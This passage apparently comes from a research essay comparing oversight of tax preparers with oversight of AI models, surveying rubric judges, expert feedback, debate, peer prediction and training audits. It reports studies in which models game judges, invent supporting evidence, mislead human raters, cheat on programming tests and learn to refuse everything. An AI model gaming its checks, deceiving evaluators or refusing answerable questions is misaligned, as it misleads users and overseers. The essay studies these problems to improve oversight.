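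Judges may also do worse on answers written by AI, which are the ones at issue here. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal cases, a model judge passed a statistical test of whether it could replace an expert when the answers were written by people, but failed when they were written by models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a further problem, which is that models trained against a rubric can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

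Some researchers doubt that rubrics are the right tool. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing attorneys judged answers to 30 legal tasks. A model had written the answers at three intended levels of quality. Some judgments were rubric scores and others were choices between two answers. Rankings based on the choices closely matched the intended order (a correlation of 0.91), while rankings based on rubric scores barely matched it (0.15). Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring. The gap looks smaller for individual judgments, where the choices were right 67% of the time and the rubric scores 54%.

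Pairwise choices wouldn't solve the tuner's problem, however. The attorneys could recognize good legal work, but her judge doesn't know the rule. Choosing between two answers also doesn't show whether either is correct.

### Written expert feedback during training

A rubric item that says "$150" is useless for a photographer with a different room. An expert's written criticism can cover both cases, because it explains what went wrong. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a way to spread a small amount of such criticism over a long training run:

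1. A cheap judge model scores the trained model's answers, and training rewards high scores.
2. At intervals, or when an expert's spot checks show that the answers have stopped improving, training pauses.
3. The expert writes detailed comments on a sample of new answers and scores them.
4. Developers use the comments to update the cheap judge, and training resumes.

The method reduces how many answers the expert has to read but doesn't make any of them easier to judge, so the expert must still be able to evaluate a whole answer.

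Ye and Benton trained one small model to write short stories and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan experiments in AI safety. They first measured how much each model improved when an expert scored every answer. For the stories, training with a cheap judge that had learned to imitate the expert's full comments achieved about 80% of that improvement with as few as one-twentieth of the expert evaluations. For the research plans, it achieved all of the improvement with one-tenth of the evaluations. Judges that learned only from the expert's numerical scores were much easier to exploit.

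Changing the cheap judge's instructions without retraining it worked less well, achieving at most about 35% of the improvement in either setting. For the research plans, the original cheap judge had already achieved 39%.

The expert in these experiments was a stronger AI model, and the method may still require too many evaluations for human experts. The story experiment would have needed roughly 150,000 evaluations without the method. A twentyfold reduction leaves 7,500, and a tax expert who spent 15 minutes on each would need almost 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

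An expert who read the $750 answer would write that the model had counted floor space where people sleep. If the cheap judge learned the principle behind that comment, it could also catch the error when a tutor deducts the family dining room. If it learned only to mark down answers containing the word "bedroom," it would miss the tutor's error and might reject a correct answer about a converted bedroom where nobody sleeps.

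### Splitting a question into checkable parts

A judge who can't assess the whole answer may be able to assess its parts. The tuner's deduction depends on whether part of a room can qualify, whether anyone else uses the corner, whether she works there regularly, how large it is, and what the rate per square foot is. Someone with the IRS publication, a tape measure and a calculator could settle nearly all of this without tax training. But knowing that these are the right parts to check takes much of the expertise the judge lacks.

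*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) breaks court cases into trees of issues and checks whether a model's reasoning deals with each issue. Two lawyers who used the trees agreed closely. Model judges were more lenient because they mistook similar legal concepts for the same one. Such a judge might, for example, confuse exclusive use with regular use.

Nagl reviews another system, LeMAJ, which splits the answer itself into separate legal points and checks each against source material. Legal experts' agreement with one another rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when they judged answers point by point. LeMAJ also matched the experts better than a model judge that scored each answer as a whole, though its correlation with their judgments was still only 0.26 on one of the two datasets.

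Splitting a question into parts can create new errors when the judge combines the answers. If a judge has a 95% chance of being right about each of five independent parts, the chance of getting all five right is 77%. In practice the parts often depend on each other. For example, a judge who wrongly decides that no part of a bedroom can qualify as a home office will never consider the size of the corner used for work.

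*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Step-by-step checks by a layperson

Zhang and colleagues propose letting one person question the model instead. The model makes a claim, and the person repeatedly chooses something to check, gets the details from the model, and carries out the check. The person gives no weight to explanations they cannot test, however persuasive. They reject the claim as soon as a check fails or time runs out, and accept it if a preset number of checks pass first.

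Suppose a conference organizer wants to know whether a model's schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has 20 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement at random has at least a 1-in-20 chance of exposing the problem. If only one is broken and the random checks can repeat, the organizer would need 59 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Checking all 20 would be quicker. Random checks save work only if a false claim is likely to fail in many places, or if one test can cover the whole claim at once. Some mathematical claims have such tests. For example, a randomized test of the product of two large tables of numbers exposes any error at least half the time. Running it five times reduces the chance of accepting a wrong product to about 3%, with much less arithmetic than multiplying the tables again.

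More checks also give a correct claim more chances to fail by accident. If there is a 97% chance in each round that the model responds adequately and the person checks correctly, a true claim survives ten rounds only 74% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of error, but applying them requires realistic estimates of how often people make mistakes. Their simulations can't provide those estimates because models played both roles. Answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

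This method suits the tuner unusually well, because she can check the facts better than any tax expert could. She could ask the model for the rule on shared rooms, read it on the IRS website, and see that $750 must be wrong. But a model could leave out a requirement, such as having no other fixed place to do her accounts. She might then check everything it listed and still accept a false claim.

### Labels that only rule answers out

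Some specialists can tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. A cardiologist may be certain that a patient's illness has nothing to do with the heart but not know what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to estimate how often a model is right.

The question must first have a fixed set of *K* possible answers. Someone picks one of them at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, researchers check whether the model avoided that answer. A correct model always avoids it. A wrong model has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers, so it avoids the rejected one with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). If *A* is the model's accuracy, the share of rejected answers it avoids is

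*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1)

which rearranges to

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

For example, a model that avoids the rejected answer on 90% of four-option questions is right about 70% of the time (3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7).

Rejections carry less information than correct answers, so researchers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many for an equally precise estimate, which is nearly four times as many in this example. With four options, the formula also turns an error of one percentage point in *q* into an error of three points in *A*.

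Yin and colleagues tested the method on several sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, 300 rejections gave an average accuracy estimate of 77%, close to the 78% from the full answer key. But a single estimate had a standard error of about eight points, compared with 2.4 for 300 ordinary answers. The method did badly on a task that involved sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, where it estimated an accuracy of 11% with a standard error of 16 points. The rejections came from the answer keys, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake.

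The tuner's question could have four options: deduct $750 for the whole room, $150 for the corner, nothing because relatives sleep there, or nothing because she earns her money in other people's homes. A specialist in the rules on where a business is based could reject the last option without knowing how exclusive use works. Rejections like this would help estimate a model's accuracy over hundreds of similar questions, but they wouldn't tell the tuner whether to deduct $750 or $150.

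### Debate between models

In debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge must be able to recognize a flaw in an answer once the opponent has pointed it out, but doesn't need to find it.

In early experiments, debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see, since the debaters could quote the important passages. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped less, or not at all, when the judge could see everything the debaters could. Some of the early success therefore seems to have come from debaters passing on evidence rather than from better judgment.

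In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming or logic problems, a critic say whether it agreed with each solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a version without a critic, in which the strong model argued for its own solution. They scored the judges on how well they identified both right and wrong solutions.

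| Debating model | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

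In the three successful pairings, the judge's chance of endorsing a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues found that these pairings differed from the others in that the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. These differences plausibly explain the success, but five pairings are far too few to establish that. Letting the models rebut each other made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may be enough.

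Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across five experiments, they asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. In the main debate experiment, people chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

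The improvement is statistically significant, but the percentages imply that 53 of the 92 people in the debate group ended up with the right answer, which isn't reliably better than tossing a coin. People who replaced their first choice with a coin toss would also have improved, from 41% to about 50%. The gap between the debate group's 57.6% and the other group's 48.8% could also be due to chance.

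Combining people's answers looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues pooled the answers into group votes that gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate added nothing.

Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Differences in the debate rules may partly explain why Elasky and colleagues saw larger gains. Their critic could agree with a correct solution, but Carro and colleagues always made one debater defend a false statement, so the judge had to choose between two polished arguments.

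In the tuner's case, a critic would probably point out that relatives sleep in the room and quote the exclusive-use rule, which a conscientious judge could look up. Debate would help less if she worked at the desk only two evenings a month, because both sides could then quote the IRS's advice to weigh all the facts and circumstances, and the judge might just choose the better-written argument.

### Testing whether answers are consistent

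A judge can look for contradictions in a model's tax advice without knowing any tax law. The simplest test is to ask the model the same question many times. If it answers $750 in 60 out of 100 attempts and $150 in the other 40, at least 40 of the answers must be wrong. In general, the error rate is at least one minus the share of the most common answer. A stricter test is to ask related questions and look for answers that can't all be true.

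This gives a minimum error rate but no maximum. Suppose the model wrongly believes that regular use of a desk qualifies the whole room:

| The tuner's question | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much can I deduct for my workspace? | $750 | $150 |
| What if the bedroom were only 100 square feet? | $500 | $150 |
| What if the same corner were in a 200-square-foot den? | $1,000 | $150 |
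| Does it matter that relatives sleep in the room? | No | Yes |

The four answers are consistent with each other, but they are all wrong. Consistency tests are better at catching slips, such as when a model gives the exclusive-use rule correctly but then multiplies by the size of the whole room, and can't catch an error that the model makes every time. GAO's undercover investigators found the same kind of consistent error among people when all ten preparers left out a child-care credit that was due.

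Agreement between different models has the same weakness. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three model judges and three human examiners graded 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. On a standard measure, agreement among the models was about twice as high as among the examiners. Most of the gap came from three answers that the grading rules did not cover. Without those, agreement was 0.79 among the models and 0.73 among the examiners. The models agreed more than the examiners mainly where experts had reason to differ, so their higher agreement is not evidence that their grades were right.

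### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps someone predict other models' answers. It rests on the idea that independent, informed answers to the same question have something in common, namely the truth. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer a question. Another model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely one of them was to give its answer, first without any help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is

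log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

Suppose another model has answered $150, and the predictor gives that answer a 20% chance. After reading a good explanation of the exclusive-use rule, it raises the chance to 60%, so the explanation scores log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. A vague "it depends" leaves the chance at 20% and scores zero. An argument for $750 lowers the chance to 10% and scores about −0.7. The scoring doesn't require the predictor to have the right deduction, but its estimates have to be reasonable.

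Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction with 37,079 questions from 85 fields. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using a predictor about one-sixtieth of its size. The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost. Retraining it on the opinions of an ordinary model judge worked less well, even when the judge was about 50 times larger than the predictor. In a separate test, ordinary judges did worse than random guessing at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. Peer prediction takes more processor time, at 20 to 80 hours for the whole question set compared with 10 to 30 for an ordinary judge.

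These results are encouraging about lying but are weaker evidence about honest mistakes. The researchers prove that when the other models are honest, honesty is a model's best strategy if they all share the same background beliefs, and approximately the best if the group is large and varied. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) notes that few schemes give good incentives without assumptions about what each participant knows. The main proofs also assume that the models do not collude. In the retraining experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers was instructed to deceive.

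If most models share the false belief of the tuner's model, the scores can favor the wrong answer. An answer of $750 then helps predict the other answers and earns a high score, while "$150" without an explanation does not. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed answer can still score well because it may reveal where others will go wrong. An answer that explained the rule and added that people often overlook it might do this.

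### Whether skill carries over from checkable questions

Developers could also avoid judging difficult answers by training a model on questions with known answers, such as the arithmetic on a tax return, and hoping that it also gets better at questions without known answers. But without a judge for those harder questions, developers can't tell whether the model has improved on them.

Wind and colleagues' German tax exams provide some evidence in favor. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason partly through training on checkable problems, scored 39%, the highest of 17 models, but it was also by far the largest. A smaller model trained to imitate its reasoning scored 20%, about the same as an ordinary model of similar size (19%). A much smaller model trained on German tax material scored 28%. Students averaged between 54% and 63%, depending on the subject, but the models tested are now old.

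Nagl cites research in which models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions. If that holds for tax, progress on checkable questions should at least produce better judges. Yin and colleagues describe a related approach that trains judges on easy problems and uses them on hard ones. The approach assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing it. That is true of many puzzles but doubtful for the tuner's question, since anyone who can reliably reject $750 must already know most of what is needed to answer it.

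Other evidence suggests that carry-over is limited. GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile on the US bar exam as a whole but about the 42nd on its essays. More recently, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's overall index but did worse on tax research than its predecessor. Elasky and colleagues say that models have progressed more slowly on tasks that programs can't check, and they don't claim that their results on debate will transfer to such tasks.

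None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on checkable questions. A better experiment would take two copies of a model, give only one of them that training, and have tax experts grade both copies' answers to open questions without knowing which copy wrote which answer. Some questions should leave out an important fact about the client, because practice at calculations such as 30 times $5 may not teach a model to ask for missing facts, such as who sleeps in the room.

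### What the methods assume about cost, delay and disagreement

| Method | Cost | Delay | Disagreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Experts can spend hours on each question | An expert can work out the answer now | Experts accept the same items |
| Written feedback | An expert can evaluate thousands of answers | An expert can judge each answer during training | The chosen expert's opinion is good enough |
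| Splitting | Each part is cheap to check | Every part can be checked now | Experts agree on the parts and how to combine them |
| Layperson's checks | The checks fit into the person's time | The evidence already exists | The claim is definitely true or false |
| Ruling out | Specialists can answer many short questions | Specialists can reject an option now | Only one option is defensible |
| Debate | The judge has time to test objections | The critic can cite evidence now | One side is clearly right |
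| Consistency | Repeated questions are cheap | None | None, but the test can't say who is right |
| Peer prediction | Several models can answer each question | None | Most models don't share the same mistake |
| Carry-over | Enough questions have answer keys | Those answers are already known | The skill extends to questions without a settled answer |

Cost is the problem these methods handle best. Drozdov and colleagues needed about four hours of attorney time to build each question and its rubric, but a model can then grade any number of answers for very little. The attorney time is worth paying for when thousands of people ask nearly the same question, but if only the tuner asked, it would cost far more than the tax at stake.

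When an answer depends on a future audit or court ruling, none of these methods removes the delay. They use an opinion available today in its place. This hardly matters for most of the tuner's question, because the rule already exists. But if a court later changed how much work counts as regular use, developers would have to revise the rubrics and retrain any judges that had learned the old interpretation.

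Disagreement is the hardest to accommodate because most of the methods reward the majority view. Nagl reports that when the examiners in the Thai study split over an issue that the rules did not cover, 22 of 26 model judges scored in or near the majority's range and none matched the dissenter, whose reading was also defensible. Nagl recommends that rubrics give credit for the argument, with a separate path for each defensible conclusion. For the tuner who works at her desk two evenings a month, a rubric could accept an answer that either allows or refuses the deduction, if it explains why her use might or might not count as regular.

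## Whether the lessons from tax preparers carry over to AI models

More checking would probably improve AI models' advice, but large, rare penalties look no more promising for models than for tax preparers. A developer can check a model far more easily than the IRS can check 870,000 preparers, because one random sample of the model's answers helps show how good its advice is across all its users. But training can make a model better at producing mistakes that its judges miss.

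The argument from preparers to models has four premises:

1. Experts keep making mistakes when hardly anyone checks their advice.
2. Weak feedback and weak incentives are a main cause of those mistakes.
3. Developers train and test AI models on similarly weak feedback in these domains.
4. More checking and penalties would work on models as they do on people.

### Whether weak feedback causes the errors

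Tax preparers fit the first premise well. They got most refunds wrong in undercover tests in 2006 and were still doing so in 2025. Doctors fit it less well, since serious diagnostic errors seem to have become less common even as hospitals performed fewer autopsies. Better scanners and tests can apparently make up for some missing feedback. AI models may resemble doctors, because developers release better models every few months. Errors on rarely checked questions could therefore become less common even if nobody checks more answers.

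Showing that weak feedback causes the errors is harder. Nobody has told a random half of preparers which of their returns were wrong and then compared the two halves' later work. The IRS's trial of warning letters came closest, but the letters mixed a reminder of the rules with a threat. Researchers can run this kind of experiment on AI models by training copies of one model on the same questions and changing only the judge that grades the answers.

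*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* did this with medical and science questions, using two judge models that marked answers against rubrics. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on roughly 80% of rubric items, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. As training went on, the researchers took the items that each copy had just begun to pass and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

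| Judge used in training | New passes the panel rejected, medical | New passes the panel rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The two copies differed only in their judge, so the weaker judge must account for most of the gap. On a separate medical test, the copy with the weaker judge peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other copy kept improving. This is better evidence that weak feedback causes errors than any available for tax preparers.

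Problems remained even with a stronger judge. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, but judges without them preferred the original's, which were also more factually correct. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for mentioning things, so training produced answers that mentioned more.

### How training can teach the mistakes that judges miss

The third premise understates the difference between preparers and models. A preparer rarely learns whether a return was right, whereas a model in training gets a score on every answer, and some of those scores are wrong. When a mistake is wrongly scored as correct, the model can learn to make it more often, while a preparer who gets no feedback may just keep making it at about the same rate.

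Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models against two judges that couldn't check facts. One judge gave higher scores to confident details. Models trained on its scores invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other judge gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Models trained on its scores invented much less, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Both judges failed to detect when a model went along with a user's wrong suggestion, but neither gave extra credit for it, and that mistake persisted without growing.

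A model trained on clients' satisfaction with its tax advice might overstate refunds more and more, because clients reward that error, while missing credits at a steady rate. Nobody seems to have tested this.

People make the same mistakes as models that act as judges. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on scores that imitated human ratings, then paid people to judge the answers, with a bonus for judging correctly. People had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often than the untrained models' answers, but the answers were barely more correct. In one reading experiment, people accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers after it was trained, compared with 41% before. The trained models learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting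 evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

Those models were small and are now old, but later experiments have found similar problems. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised users' satisfaction and made misleading language more common. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight training runs. On a medical test, the model that learned self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 for a copy trained without the bonus. Models exploited a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to accompany good answers. A definite dollar figure often accompanies good tax answers,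 so a model would probably learn early in training to exploit a judge's bias toward dollar figures.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the same arithmetic applies to tax. Suppose a model makes calculation errors on 10% of questions and exclusive-use errors on another 10%. Its judge catches 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, and training removes whatever the judge catches. The model's error rate falls from 20% to 9%, but the share of its errors that the judge catches also falls, from 55% to 28%, because most of the remaining errors are about exclusive use. A developer who measured the judge only before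 training would think it catches about twice the share of errors that it now does.

Having a second judge re-mark a model's answers can reveal whether the model is exploiting the judge used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes an experiment in which a stronger judge from a different model family re-marked the answers every 20 training steps. A training judge that is only generous will give marks that are too high by a constant amount, but if its marks rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting it.

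It is uncertain how much of this applies to tax models in use today, because developers publish little about how they train them on tax. Feedback on computing a return can be excellent, since a program can check every line, but feedback on legal research and on questioning clients is probably much weaker. The third premise therefore holds for only part of a preparer's job, though that part includes asking clients for relevant facts, such as who sleeps in the spare bedroom.

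### Why one model is easier to check than thousands of preparers

A random sample of 400 answers would measure a model's error rate to within about five percentage points, and the result would apply to all its users. A sample of 400 returns would measure the error rate of preparers as a group just as precisely, but a client would learn almost nothing from it about her own preparer. Auditing 30 clients of every preparer in the country would take 26 million audits.

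The sample has to come from questions that people really ask. An average can hide poor results on a particular topic. If 5% of the questions concern home offices, only about 20 of the 400 answers will be about them. Each new version needs a new sample, since it may do worse on tax than its predecessor, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in Vals AI's test.

Scripted cases are also much cheaper to run on a model than on preparers. In an afternoon, a researcher could give a model a thousand versions of the piano tuner's case, changing one fact at a time, such as whether relatives visit, how large the corner is, or how many evenings she works there, to see which facts change the answer. A human preparer would become suspicious after a few such similar cases, but a model without memory of earlier conversations would have no record of the repetition. Scripts can still reveal that they are tests, for example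 through a file name that includes the word "test," a kind of slip that Bowkis and colleagues mention.

Finally, providers can keep a record of every conversation. IRS auditors often can't tell whether the preparer or the client left out cash income, but a log shows whether the client mentioned the income and whether the model asked, though not whether the client told the truth. Privacy law may also limit who can read the log. Morris, Manning & Martin's *When Is Consent Enough* explains that the confidentiality rules for tax information cover some businesses that provide auxiliary services as well as ordinary preparers, whether or not those businesses charge a fee.

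### Why one model's mistakes can do more harm

Suppose a tax rule affects a million people, divided equally among 10,000 preparers. If each preparer independently has a 10% chance of misunderstanding the rule, about 100,000 returns will be wrong, almost certainly between 90,000 and 110,000. If all million people use one model with the same 10% chance of misunderstanding it, the expected number of wrong returns is still 100,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million.

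Preparers aren't really independent of each other, as the missed child-care credits showed, but their clients have a chance of getting different answers. Even different AI models may share a mistake because their developers used similar data and training methods. The Tax Adviser lists wrong information reaching taxpayers at scale among the risks of AI for tax authorities. Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* describes an error that could easily spread this way. A chatbot told a client that cryptocurrency income under $3,000 didn't need to be reported, and the client is now in trouble with the IRS.

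A common error that a model repeats with every user is easy to find and fix. If a model always gets the home office rule wrong, reviewers will find the error in the first few home office answers they check in a random sample. Correcting the model once then protects every later user, whereas nobody can correct 10,000 preparers at once.

Rare errors are more worrying. Suppose a model answers 100 million tax questions a year and makes a particular mistake on one question in 10,000. It will mislead 10,000 people, but a random sample of 400 answers has a 96% chance of not including the mistake. To find it, developers would need scripted cases about unusual situations, which someone would have to think of first.

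### How large a training penalty has to be

Suppose a developer trains a model on a cheap judge's scores and also audits a random share *p* of the answers. A wrong but pleasing answer scores *D* more than a right one. The audits flag wrong answers at rate *d* and right answers at rate *f*, and each flag costs *F* points. On average, a wrong answer loses *pdF* and a right answer loses *pfF*. The right answer comes out ahead only if the difference between these losses is greater than *D*, which means that

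*F* > *D* / (*p*(*d* − *f*))

Suppose *D* is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the developer audits 1% of answers, and audits flag 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The penalty for a flagged answer must then exceed 0.3 / (0.01 × 0.7), or about 43 times the judge's whole scale. If the developer audits 10% of answers, a penalty of 4.3 times the scale is enough. If the audits flag right and wrong answers equally often, no penalty works.

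This is Becker's reasoning about crime without the difficulty of collecting penalties. The IRS collects less than a fifth of the penalties it charges preparers, but a developer can always subtract the points. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition from Becker's work. They also point out that "incentive" has a narrower meaning here, because the penalty only makes certain answers less likely in future and doesn't require the model to reason about rewards.

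Telling a model about a penalty is therefore different from training it with one. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models by telling them how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and allowing them to decline. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty was 100 points. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models usually chose truthful reports when researchers listed each option's expected payoff and the truthful one had the highest. They chose truthful reports much less often when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audits. So although warning letters changed preparers' returns, a warning in the instructions may have little effect on a model.

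Very large penalties may also fail in training. GRPO, a common training method, has the model write several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and usually divides by the spread of the scores. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this division limits the effect of a penalty, much as bankruptcy limits the effect of a fine on a tax preparer. In a group of eight, the adjusted score of a single flagged answer can't fall below about −2.5, however large the penalty. The other seven each get about +0.35, including any wrong answers that the audit missed.

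The formula fails in that case. Suppose four of the eight answers are wrong and outscore the right ones by 0.3. If 1% of answers are audited, about 96% of such groups contain no flagged answer, and in those groups training favors the wrong answers at full strength. The occasional flag can't make up for that, however large the penalty is. If a developer leaves out the division, the formula holds on average, but a few enormous penalties will dominate the training.

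### What audits did in training experiments

Wang, Du and colleagues tested whether frequent small penalties work better than rare large ones. They kept the audit rate times the penalty constant, so a simple version of Becker's model would predict no difference. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6% of the time with no audits, 67.2% with audits of 2% and a penalty setting of 50, and 71.4% with audits of 20% and a setting of 5. The audits also replaced the weaker judge's score with a better one, so more audits meant better feedback as well as more penalties. A run with audits of 5% and no penalty reached only 68.0%, which suggests that the penalties accounted for much of the improvement.

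Auditing 20% of the experiment's roughly 307,000 answers required about 61,000 audits. A stronger model did them, but a tax expert who spent 15 minutes on each would need about eight years of full-time work. Auditing 2% would take the expert less than a year, but audits at that rate hardly helped.

Better targeting may reduce the number of audits needed. Li and colleagues worked with programming tasks in which a model could cheat by supplying its own test. The model cheated in about a quarter of its answers at the start, and this rose to 53% without audits. Random audits of a third of the apparently successful answers left the rate between 36% and 56%. The researchers then audited the same share but focused on the questions where the fewest of the model's 16 attempts had passed, because training reinforces a lone success most. Cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps, and this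 method used about half as many audits because there were soon fewer answers left to check.

The size of the penalty mattered too. When a caught cheat got the same score as an ordinary failure, targeted audits left cheating at 46%. When the score for a caught cheat was as far below the failure score as the success score was above it, cheating almost disappeared. An even larger penalty didn't make up for too few audits. At an audit rate of 10%, it suppressed cheating only temporarily, and cheating later reached 45%.

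The two groups disagree about targeting. Wang, Du and colleagues found that random audits improved answers about as much per audit as targeted ones. But they targeted answers on which two judges disagreed, while Li and colleagues targeted the answers that training was about to reinforce most. Wang, Du and colleagues also found slightly more answers than expected just below their audit threshold, which could mean the model was learning to avoid audits or could be chance. A sensible developer would use targeted audits to train the model and separate random audits to measure it.

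These results support what the fourth premise says about checking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also found that auditing a quarter of accepted answers helped a tiny model on an artificial task. All three studies used small models and automatic, fairly reliable audits. None shows that the same methods work when the auditor is an accountant who gets tired and sometimes makes the same mistake as the model.

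Penalties can also affect the auditor. Agarwal and colleagues consider a second model that earns a reward *r* for catching a wrong answer, pays *a* for each audit and loses *b* for accusing a right answer. At the point where neither model gains by changing its behavior, the share of right answers is

(*r* − *a*) / (*r* + *b*)

The penalty for wrong answers doesn't appear in the formula. If *r* is 1, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, then 60% of answers are right at any penalty large enough to have an effect, because the auditor checks less when the penalty is larger. Raising *r*, the auditor's reward, to 3 increases the share to 83%. Real training may never settle at this point, so the formula is mainly useful as a warning that the auditor needs incentives too.

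### How false flags encourage refusals

A model can avoid flags by refusing to answer. Suppose the judge gives 0.7 to a right answer, 1.0 to a wrong but pleasing one and 0.4 to a refusal. The developer isn't sure how large the penalty for a flag should be and chooses 200 to be safe. Audits check 1% of answers and flag 80% of the wrong ones they check, along with a fraction *f* of the right ones. After penalties, wrong answers average −0.6 and right answers average 0.7 − 2*f*. Training will then favor answering over refusing only when the chance of being right is greater than 1 / (1.3 − 2*f*).

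| Right answers that audits wrongly flag | Chance of being right needed to make answering worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | Refusing always scores better |

In the last row, the model would do best to refuse every question, even those it would certainly get right. McLaughlin warns that preparers may similarly react to penalties by turning away eligible clients.

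Some refusals are worth encouraging. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that tests encourage guessing when they give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know." *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains one remedy, which is to score a right answer 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*λ*. Answering then has a higher expected score than refusing only when the chance of being right is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

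In practice, training can make models too reluctant to answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed penalty of 1 often led models to refuse everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains how this can happen. If a model starts by answering nearly everything and loses points on average, training makes all answers less likely, including good ones. Once the model rarely answers, it rarely earns the points that would teach it to answer again, so recovery is extremely slow.

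Developers can also penalize needless refusals. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model without such a penalty became much less accurate on questions it could have answered, and adding the penalty recovered some of that accuracy. But someone has to decide which refusals were needless, and for a tax question that may require as much expertise as judging an answer.

### Audit results that arrive after a model is gone

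If an IRS audit takes two years and a developer replaces its model every four months, the result arrives six models later. Penalizing the old model would be pointless by then, and the current one may have stopped making the mistake or started making others.

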